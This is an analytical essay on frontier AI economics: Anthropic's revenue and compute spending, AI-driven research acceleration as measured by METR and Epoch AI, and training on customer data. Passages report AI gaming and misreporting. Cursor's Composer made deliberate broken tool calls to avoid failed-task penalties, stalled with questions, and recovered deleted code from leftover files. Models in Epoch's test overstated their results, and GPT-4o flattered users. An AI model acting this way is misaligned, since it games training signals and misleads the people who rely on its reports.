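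Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives the second-quarter figures, and subtracting them from the half-year totals gives the first quarter. Compute costs were 58 per cent of revenue in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

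| 2026 | Revenue | Compute | Revenue per dollar of compute | Revenue as a share of all operating costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | $1.40 | 74% |
| April–June | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | $2.08 | 109% |
| July–September | $17.0bn | $9.8bn | $1.72 | 97% |

In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. Within about six months, its revenue covered all of its compute and most of its other costs. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times that of a year earlier, although Epoch AI had warned early in the year that growth might already be slowing from ten times a year to seven.

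The developers spent much of this money on chips. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates for Epoch AI that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year.

The expansion became more expensive over the summer. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on $5.0 billion of short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Short-term compute made up about half of the quarter's compute bill and costs much more than compute under multi-year contracts. A developer that wants chips sooner than its contracts provide them gets less compute for each extra dollar,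 so its research can't grow as fast as its sales.

Chips will probably stay scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an informal estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably goes to companies other than the frontier developers, so a rich developer can still expand its compute faster than chip production grows for a while by outbidding other buyers.

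It is harder to show that a better model leads to more sales. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, connects the slowdown with a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. Users disliked several releases of its Opus model, and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Model quality is only one possible cause, because businesses may also use less AI in the summer and Anthropic had cut some prices.

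Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. A frontier developer that falls behind could therefore lose research money within months.

### What investors pay for

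Until recently, investors covered most of these companies' costs. Anthropic's revenue covered about 36 per cent of its operating costs in the first half of 2025, based on the revenue and losses given in Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. OpenAI's revenue that year was $13.07 billion, or 38 per cent of its $34 billion in costs, according to audited accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Those accounts reached the press without an official filing. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute and also a major shareholder.

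OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Its revenue had been growing about 3.4-fold a year, and another year at that rate would bring in about $44 billion. That would not cover the compute, let alone salaries, and OpenAI reportedly expected slower growth. It therefore probably still depends on investors to fund much of its research, while Anthropic almost covers its own costs.

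Investors' money now serves Anthropic mostly to reassure suppliers that it can pay them. Mowshowitz calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. But it has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. According to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), about $69.8 billion of this falls due within 12 months of the end of September, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. Nearly half of the $895 billion falls due by the end of 2030. By June, customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future service. Few suppliers would accept such commitments from a company without a large reserve, and even with Anthropic's reserve, Broadcom, a chip company, is backing one $63 billion deal.

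Investors are therefore betting that future models will sell far better than today's. Tully reported an expected valuation for Anthropic of $1.8–2.0 trillion, or 27 to 29 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If investors lost confidence, Anthropic could pay to run its current chips from sales for some time, but it could hardly keep quadrupling its compute every year.

Google and Meta can pay for AI research out of advertising revenue. A company with a very profitable older business can stay at the frontier for years without selling much AI. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with about 1.7 million for OpenAI, with Anthropic well behind.

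### How little compute customers use

The revenue loop works best when customers use a small share of the compute and pay a lot for it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on inference. Final training runs for released models used a minority of the research compute, and experiments used much of the rest.

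Anthropic's split two years later is surprisingly similar. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and under a third to serving customers. Kahn puts the cost of serving them at $2.4 billion, or about 27 per cent of the bill. (Kahn also gives $9.7 billion as the cost of computing and infrastructure for research, but that exceeds the whole compute bill, so it must include other costs such as salaries.)

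Customers use so little of Anthropic's compute because they pay far more than it costs to serve them. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion serving customers, leaving $13.9 billion, about twice what it spent on all its other compute. A year earlier, serving customers cost about $1.0 billion and revenue was $1.2 billion. Revenue grew 14-fold while serving costs little more than doubled, partly because Anthropic learned to run its models more cheaply and partly because customers paid for more valuable work.

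This is strong evidence that the revenue channel can work, and probably the most encouraging evidence in this comparison for diffusion-first advocates. Delivery used about a quarter of Anthropic's compute and paid for everything else, whereas at Alibaba, Lin said, it used the vast majority of the model team's compute.

Anthropic earned much of this money from large customers, not by spreading AI widely. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent over $100,000 in the past year, and about 250 of these had spent over $10 million. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue. A few hundred demanding businesses, many of them buying help with programming, seem to be enough to finance a frontier laboratory, provided they think its model is worth a premium. A government that put a free model into every school and clinic would spread AI much further but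 earn the model's developers almost nothing.

### AI that does AI research

The research loop works inside a single company. Researchers give a model part of their work, such as writing code, running experiments or diagnosing failed training runs. This lets them do more research with the same staff and chips, and the next model can take on a larger share of the work. Mowshowitz reads this as Anthropic's core business plan and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

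In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the rise is so large that even fairly biased ratings probably wouldn't account for all of it.

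If work that a model leads took no human time at all, and people did everything else at the old speed, research would go faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1/(1 − s)

where s is the share of the work that the model leads. For s = 0.26 the factor is 1.35, and research doubles in speed only when s reaches one half. Models also help with work that people lead, however, so the real effect could be larger.

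Code is easier to count than research progress. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note from before the prospectus, reported that Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code a day as in 2021–24. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. This does not mean that Anthropic's research is moving 45 times as fast.

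Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has tried to work out what such figures imply. If an engineer spends half the week writing code and half on other work, and every project needs the two in fixed proportions, then even instant coding could at most double the engineer's code output. An eightfold rise means the proportions are not fixed. Engineers must be using more code for each hour of other work, and the question is how much the extra code is worth. For example, if research output were the square root of code multiplied by other work, eight times as much code would multiply it by about 2.8.

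Kwa presents the argument as personal opinion, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it. One participant in the same discussion thought that engineers now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. More tests at the same success rate would still produce more good ideas, unless engineers are now trying ideas that they would once have rejected without a test.

### What METR measured

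In May 2026 METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had shown that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating it completely.

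Anthropic later gave METR access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal and a way to check the result) about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

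This is the best evidence so far that the research loop has started to raise the frontier growth rate, g. It is better than the survey because METR looked at how fast the models improved rather than asking researchers how productive they felt. But outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that publishing it could accelerate other developers. Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals could absorb its methods quickly if they knew them, which means a high c in the catch-up model.

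Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo reports that the company warned investors in its filing of 2 November that it might meet this threshold imminently. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current models.

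METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November, covers models from several developers. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that a model completes half the time. This time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. On a newer, harder set of tasks, it is now up to 27 hours for public models and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

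A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase in a year, so a follower six months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long. If the trend held, models would reach 170 hours, roughly a month of one person's work, in late summer 2027. That would come close to the research test for transformative AI and leave little time for a strategy that expects its returns through factories and schools. The trend may break, though. METR's tasks are also mostly in software and have answers that a tester can check, and someone still has to catch the failures of a model that succeeds half the time.

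### Can models find new ideas?

Epoch AI tested something closer to invention in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026. It asked models to develop a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. Two models that had not seen the human method ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and their write-ups overstated what they had done. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the problem.

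This result is compatible with METR's. Most research consists of building, running and debugging things whose purpose is already clear, and a model that does this well can double the speed of a laboratory whose people still supply the ideas. Epoch AI's test was also demanding. The human method was a success that other researchers had thought worth reporting, and nobody counted the failed attempts of others who had looked for something similar. A fairer comparison might give a model hundreds of attempts. But laboratories can't run hundreds of expensive attempts for every idea, and a model that exaggerates its results makes each attempt more work to check.

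If people still have to supply the ideas, AI research will speed up until most of the time is spent waiting for human judgement, and then its pace will level off. If models learn to supply ideas too, it could keep accelerating until something else runs short, most likely compute.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates had usually been too high. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

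These statements are consistent if most of the compute goes into finding the algorithms, as it apparently did at OpenAI in 2024. A team has to test an idea to know whether it works, often at several sizes, and most ideas fail. The final training run can then be quite small. A follower can copy the winning idea with little compute, but it needs many chips for experiments to find the next one. If the leader keeps its algorithms secret, the follower also has to repeat the failed experiments.

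### Does the research loop need customers?

The research loop needs a very good model, enough chips for experiments, and people who can choose between ideas and check results. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and only some of them do research. The loop doesn't require hospitals or steelworks to use the model, so a developer could, in principle, keep its best model for internal use.

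Thousands of companies can rent a frontier model, but few have the chips to train a comparable one or the unpublished results of past experiments. Using AI to do AI research therefore favours companies already at the frontier. A follower can do the same with a weaker model and fewer chips, as Chinese developers presumably do, but present evidence suggests it will gain less.

Customers matter because they pay for the chips. Anthropic's third-quarter costs were about $14.4 billion, excluding stock-based pay and the donation charges, and it had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including an unused credit line. Without revenue from customers, that money would last about two and a half years at a constant rate of spending, or just over a year if compute spending kept growing fourfold a year and other costs stayed flat.

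A developer that expected AI to automate most research within a year could therefore stop selling and move the quarter of its compute that serves customers to research. If it expected this to take three years, it would need either customers or much more patient investors. In practice, stopping sales would frighten investors and give up several billion dollars of revenue a month in exchange for a modest increase in research compute. Anthropic's serving costs are so low compared with its revenue that it has little reason to stop selling.

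The split between research and inference compute is also becoming less meaningful. When a laboratory uses thousands of copies of a model to write code and run experiments, it counts the computing as research, but it is the same kind of computing that customers use. As that use grows, a developer may become the most valuable customer for its own best model. It would then have a reason to sell less of that model's time, or to charge more for it, when diffusion advocates would want the model to spread.

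### Cheap models from below

Competition from cheap models could weaken the revenue loop. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that American companies, large and small, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs were making a national security case, so they had reason to stress how far adoption had gone. Their examples also don't show how much spending moved away from American developers, since a company can use a cheap model for easy tasks and an expensive one for hard tasks.

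Anthropic's accounts suggest that the pressure on prices was modest until September. Nolan reports that price cuts that came with new models, together with contractual discounts, took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters, while total revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Some of the discounting was probably voluntary. Kahn describes Anthropic offering cheaper tokens to customers who sign fixed multi-year contracts, which lowers its current revenue but makes future revenue more certain.

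Larger price cuts would do much more harm. The table takes Anthropic's first-half figures and supposes that competition had halved its prices.

| | Revenue | Cost of serving customers | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | $16.3bn | $2.4bn | $13.9bn |
| Half the price, same usage | $8.1bn | $2.4bn | $5.7bn |
| Half the price, double the usage | $16.3bn | $4.8bn | $11.5bn |

Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion on compute that was not used to serve customers, so in the second row its sales would no longer pay for its research compute, let alone its staff. In the third row revenue recovers, but if Anthropic could not add to its chips, customers would use over half of them, up from about a quarter. AI would have spread further, but the leading developer would have fewer chips for research. Its position would be closer to the one Lin described at Alibaba.

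Slower expansion would also delay the arrival of transformative AI. As an illustration, if transformative AI required 16 times the leader's current research compute, the leader would reach it in two years at fourfold annual growth and in about two and a half years at threefold growth. The delay would be shorter if better algorithms or AI researchers contributed more than this assumes. This is a real-world version of the worry in Barro and Sala-i-Martin's model, where cheap copying reduces the leader's reward for inventing. The copier gains little from free downloads, so the gap between the countries narrows mainly because the leader has slowed.

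There are several reasons to expect a smaller effect. While demand for tokens exceeds supply, a frontier developer that loses its least profitable customers can use the freed chips for research or to serve customers who pay more. PitchBook thinks a benchmark lead loses half its value in six to 12 months, but that switching costs last longer because open-weight models lack the support and integration that large businesses buy. By September, Anthropic's customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much with it as they had been then, though that growth came during a boom and many of them can leave at short notice.

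Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading developers' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Meanwhile, open-weight models got much better and cheaper. Todd thinks fierce competition from these models tends to keep prices below what models are worth to users. So far, cheap models have probably reduced the revenue that leading developers can reinvest, but have not stopped its growth.

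The House chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open-weight models. The ban would return some customers to American developers. But a good American open-weight model would compete with Anthropic and OpenAI for those customers, and for businesses that now avoid Chinese models for security reasons. The United States would gain a safer supply of cheap AI, but its frontier developers might have less money for research than they do now.

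## Using customer and factory data to train better models

Anthropic's customers fund its research and leave a record of their work each time they give Claude a task. China's Economic Daily described a flywheel in which these records improve the next model. Any rich company can buy chips, but only the company that provides a product has the records of how people use it. If such records improve models a great deal, a country with more users has an advantage that its rivals can't simply buy.

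Coding tools offer the clearest evidence, because programmers show within seconds or minutes whether the AI's work was any good.

### From a keystroke to a reward

Cursor, an American code editor with AI built in, has a feature called Tab that predicts the programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to reject it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how Cursor trains Tab's model on these choices using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outcomes instead of showing it correct answers.

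Cursor first has to turn each choice into a number. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by speaking up only when it has at least a 25 per cent chance of being right. Cursor's real reward also takes account of the length of the suggestion. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters according to the rule

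change = step size × reward × gradient of log(probability of that suggestion)

The gradient is the direction of parameter change that makes the suggestion more likely. Training moves the parameters in that direction if the reward is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

The rule only works on suggestions made by the current version of the model, so after each adjustment Cursor must release the new version, wait for programmers to react and train again. Each round takes one and a half to two hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so a round can draw on roughly 25 to 33 million of them. These data go stale quickly, so the current rate of use matters more than the total so far, as with Lockheed's production experience. A rival that obtained last year's logs couldn't train on them in the same way.

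The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). For example, if programmers accepted 250 of 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 253 of 790 from the new one and reject 213 fewer. Most of the gain came from interrupting programmers less often. That makes a better product, but it isn't clear that the model got much better at writing code.

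The choice of reward matters too. GitHub, which makes the rival tool Copilot, writes in *The road to better completions* that it first tried to maximise the acceptance rate and found that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how many of the accepted characters stay in the programmer's code.

### Longer tasks and noisier signals

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes collecting billions of tokens from users' sessions, converting users' reactions into rewards, and releasing an updated model as often as every five hours. When different groups of users received different versions, edits by the new version of Composer 1.5 stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and its users sent 3.13 per cent fewer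 dissatisfied replies.

These are modest gains for that much data. The signal is noisy because a programmer may delete a good edit when the plan changes, so Cursor needs very large batches to see any progress. Composer also found ways to collect rewards without doing the work. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks it would probably fail. At another point, Composer put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

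The larger improvements came from simulation. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor's research team built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. The team first trained Kimi on more code, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks in simulated copies of Cursor's working environment. Customers contributed mainly by showing the team which kinds of task to simulate.

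| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the starting point) | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions, but only 9 and 14 points higher on the two public tests. Even those smaller gains may be overstated. The table uses Cursor's own test runs where available, and Moonshot had reported a score of 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, almost the same as Composer 2's. CursorBench may well be closer to real work, though, because its typical task requires changing 181 lines of code from a vague request, compared with 7 to 10 lines in the SWE-bench tests.

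Cursor, a company far smaller than the frontier developers, came close to matching their best coding models at a lower price. Moonshot supplied the underlying model, but Cursor had the records of how programmers used Composer.

### Product data in a general model

Composer is a specialized model, and a model that could do most AI research would need broader abilities. Cursor had users but not enough compute to train a large general model, while SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that makes the Grok models, had a very large stock of chips. The two became partners in April 2026, and Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had finished buying it. SpaceX paid $60 billion, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*.

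The partners released Grok 4.5 in July. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, its training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which record how programmers and AI agents work with code. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 54 on its broad Intelligence Index, 16 points above Grok 4.3 and fourth among all models. As a coding agent, it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

That is the best evidence so far that product data can improve a general model, but several things changed at once. Grok 4.5 had three times as many parameters as its predecessor, and its training also drew on scientific problems, research papers and new practice tasks. Its accuracy on a test of factual knowledge rose from 35 to 52 per cent, a gain more easily explained by the model's size than by data from programmers' sessions. One would expect Cursor's data to help with coding and other multi-step tasks, where Grok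 4.5 is strong, but nobody has published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without that data.

Grok 4.6 followed about a month later and scored 61, behind only two Anthropic models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) credits a longer training run, model-generated text, high-quality engineering data and a better training recipe. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, told Cursor's staff in August that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind. In November he admitted that the next model, Grok 4.8, was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5, though he predicted that Grok 5 could overtake it within months (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026)). One of the most popular coding tools and one of the largest stocks of chips have brought SpaceX near the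 frontier but not past it. Anthropic and OpenAI also have popular coding tools, so Cursor's data may only have given SpaceX something its rivals already had.

### When users reward the wrong thing

A programmer can run a model's code to see whether it works, but people who ask a chatbot for advice often never find out whether it was good. Their ratings therefore mostly reflect whether the answer was pleasant to read.

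On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

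OpenAI's checks didn't catch the flattery. The new version did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company trusted the favourable results and released it. More ratings would not have helped, because these users preferred the flattering model. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent information, so the ratings were probably not the only cause of the flattery.

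The episode is a warning for any plan to improve models through mass adoption. Most people a national programme would reach will use AI for everyday questions, where developers can easily collect ratings but will struggle to check whether the answers are correct. Data from a small number of users whose work can be tested for correctness may help a developer much more than ratings from millions of people.

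### Miles driven by Tesla and Waymo

Self-driving cars should be a good case for training models on customer data, since every journey produces video and a record of what the driver did. Tesla and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, use this data in nearly opposite ways.

Tesla sells cars with cameras and a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving. The owner has to watch the road, and Tesla can treat a takeover by the owner as a sign that the system went wrong. By late 2025, customers had driven more than 6 billion miles with the system on. Waymo runs its own taxis, about 2,500 at the time, which carry laser scanners and radar as well as cameras and drive only in areas it has mapped in detail. They had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel, so Tesla had nearly 50 times as many miles.

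Waymo still opened a driverless taxi service to the public several years before Tesla, in Phoenix in 2020. By 2025 it reported about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Tesla launched its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat of each car, and began removing the employees from some cars only in January 2026.

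Most driving is uneventful, and a model learns almost nothing from the billionth mile of quiet motorway. Waymo can replay and alter difficult moments in simulation, where it has driven billions of miles, so it gets far more practice from each one.

In Tesla's favor, only a very large fleet meets the rarest dangers often enough for a company to learn from them directly. At the US rate of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, Tesla's 6 billion miles would include about 72 deaths, and Waymo's 127 million would include between one and two. Tesla is also attempting a harder problem, driving almost anywhere with cheap sensors, and could expand much faster than Waymo if it succeeds. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, because the companies' sensors, maps and ambitions also differ, but it does show that a 50-fold advantage in data was not enough to overcome those differences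 by 2025.

### Robots and factories

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but no comparable archive exists of robots handling objects. China had about 2 million industrial robots in its factories in 2024, more than any other country, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most of these machines repeat a programmed movement thousands of times a day. Their records help engineers maintain the production line but contain few of the unexpected situations from which a more general robot could learn.

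China is therefore paying people to produce the data. In state-backed training centres in Beijing, Shanghai and other cities, workers wearing headsets repeatedly steer robots through tasks such as folding clothes or stacking boxes. The Shanghai company AgiBot has published a large collection of this kind, with over 1 million recorded attempts at 217 tasks. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) reported that robot-control models first trained on this collection did 30 per cent better on average than models trained on Open X-Embodiment, an earlier international collection, and that they also did better in unfamiliar settings.

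This is evidence that more robot data make a more general robot, which matters a great deal for manufacturing, but not that they make a model better at mathematics, programming or research. AgiBot also collected the data in a purpose-built facility with paid operators, so it didn't first need robots working in thousands of factories.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, Tsinghua University, 2024) used over 40,000 human demonstrations to measure which data are worth collecting. A robot's ability to handle new places and objects rose steadily with the number of places and objects in its training data. After enough demonstrations in one place, more from that place made almost no difference. Four people working for one afternoon could collect enough varied data for a robot to succeed about 90 per cent of the time at a simple task in places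 it had never seen. On this evidence, one robot in each of a thousand workshops would produce far more useful training data than a thousand robots on the same line. AI Plus could provide that variety if many kinds of business adopt flexible robots and agree to share their records.

### When more data stop helping

Economists found a similar pattern at Amazon, although there a different kind of data ran out of value. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, studied the company's weekly forecasts of how much of each product it would sell. Amazon could learn from a longer sales history for each product or from a larger number of products. In theory, both should reduce the error with diminishing returns, roughly in proportion to

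1/√N + 1/√T

where N is the number of products and T is the number of weeks of history. Going from 25 weeks to 100 halves the second term, and halving it again takes 400 weeks.

Longer histories improved the forecasts, with diminishing returns, but adding products made essentially no difference in most lines of merchandise. Forecasts also improved over the years even after Bajari and colleagues controlled for both kinds of data, which they took as a sign of gradually better forecasting methods. Amazon's huge catalogue therefore gave it less of an advantage in forecasting than one might expect. Because robots need varied data while sales forecasts need long histories, a government can't assume that a larger total of data will produce better AI regardless of its kind.

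How long a data advantage lasts depends on how soon additional data stops helping much. Suppose n user sessions provide n/(n + k) of the most that such data could ever add, where k is the number of sessions that gives half of it. A leader has 100 million sessions and a follower has 10 million. If k is 1 million, the leader has 99 per cent of the possible benefit and the follower has 91 per cent, so the follower has nearly caught up. If k is 100 million, the leader has 50 per cent and the follower has 9 per cent.

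Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage*, built a much fuller model of firms that compete for customers while learning from their data. In their model, a leader's advantage depends on the shape of each firm's learning curve, how much data each firm already has, and which firm customers expect to win. They also distinguish between pooling customers' data to improve the product for everyone and using each customer's data to improve the product for that customer alone.

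When a coding assistant learns one company's habits, that company has a good reason not to switch. This protects the developer's revenue but doesn't make the underlying model more capable. Only learning from many customers' pooled data can do that, and it is the kind of learning that customers' lawyers are most likely to forbid.

### Tasks that need no customers

Developers can increasingly make their own training tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one method that starts with a working program and a large set of tests. An AI agent deletes a feature, and the model in training has to rebuild it. The tests show whether it succeeded, with no user involved. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. For Grok 4.5, engineers specified problems and how to check the answers, and large groups of AI agents built the practice environments. Cursor says some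 of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 cost an average of $0.44 a task in Cursor's own program, compared with $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. The article also reports that Composer 2.5 did better than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their lower settings.

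Synthetic tasks have their own faults. Composer 2.5 sometimes recovered a deleted feature from leftover files instead of rebuilding it. Tests also can't capture what a customer wanted when the request was vague, and Jackson and colleagues think simulating the user is much harder than simulating the user's computer. For such judgements, developers hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write tasks and mark the answers. Mercor, which recruits these experts, was paying them over $1.5 million a day in late 2025. A follower can also hire experts without first having a large market.

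Customers still help developers find out what their models should practise, as Zhipu did when users complained about its attempt at Plants vs. Zombies. This requires varied, demanding users, but not necessarily very many.

Wide use helps even less with AI research, the skill that matters most for reaching transformative AI soon. The most relevant training data comes from people doing that research, and most of them work for the developers themselves. Anthropic's engineers already hand Claude much of their daily work, and they know within hours or days whether an experiment ran properly. A thousand of them probably produce better training data for this purpose than a hundred million people asking everyday questions, and rivals can't get that data by spreading their own models more widely.

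## Forecasting models that include deployment

Several groups have built models that forecast when AI will be able to do most human work. These models make different assumptions about how selling current AI affects the development of later AI. In some, economic growth pays for more chips. Others focus on AI that improves its own software and hardly include customers. None of the main models includes the flywheel that the Economic Daily described, in which usage data improves the next AI model.

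### Broad automation

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (March 2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that AI will raise growth mostly by doing ordinary jobs rather than research and development (R&D). American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022, and they credited R&D with only 0.4 points of that. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so AI that could do any job would earn far more outside research. The larger economy could then invest more in chips and other capital and learn from practice, and Erdil and Barnett thought growth might reach ten times today's rate.

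This argument is about where the money will come from, and it doesn't settle when transformative AI will arrive. Automating a few thousand AI researchers would add little to national output but might bring transformative AI years sooner. Erdil and Barnett replied that research requires such broad skills that AI will take over most ordinary jobs before it can do a researcher's whole job. They judged that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform. But medical scientists handle tissue samples and toxic materials, while AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers, so the argument is weaker for AI research, the one field where automation would compound.

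The essay gives no date but describes AI taking over jobs over several years or even decades. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host asked Erdil why full automation of remote work should take another 30 years, and Erdil's colleague Tamay Besiroglu suggested taking about five years off that forecast. Erdil, Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate ordinary work, in 2025, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

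### GATE's loop, step by step

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) expresses a similar idea as a mathematical model of the world economy. An imaginary planner divides the world's output to maximize a typical household's consumption over time, giving more weight to earlier consumption.

1. The planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI. The AI money buys chips, research on better chips and research on better software.
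2. New chips add to the stock, which loses 30 per cent of its value each year. Expanding the stock quickly costs disproportionately more.
3. Multiplying the stock's computing power by the efficiency of the software gives effective compute. Software that is twice as efficient is worth as much as twice the chips.
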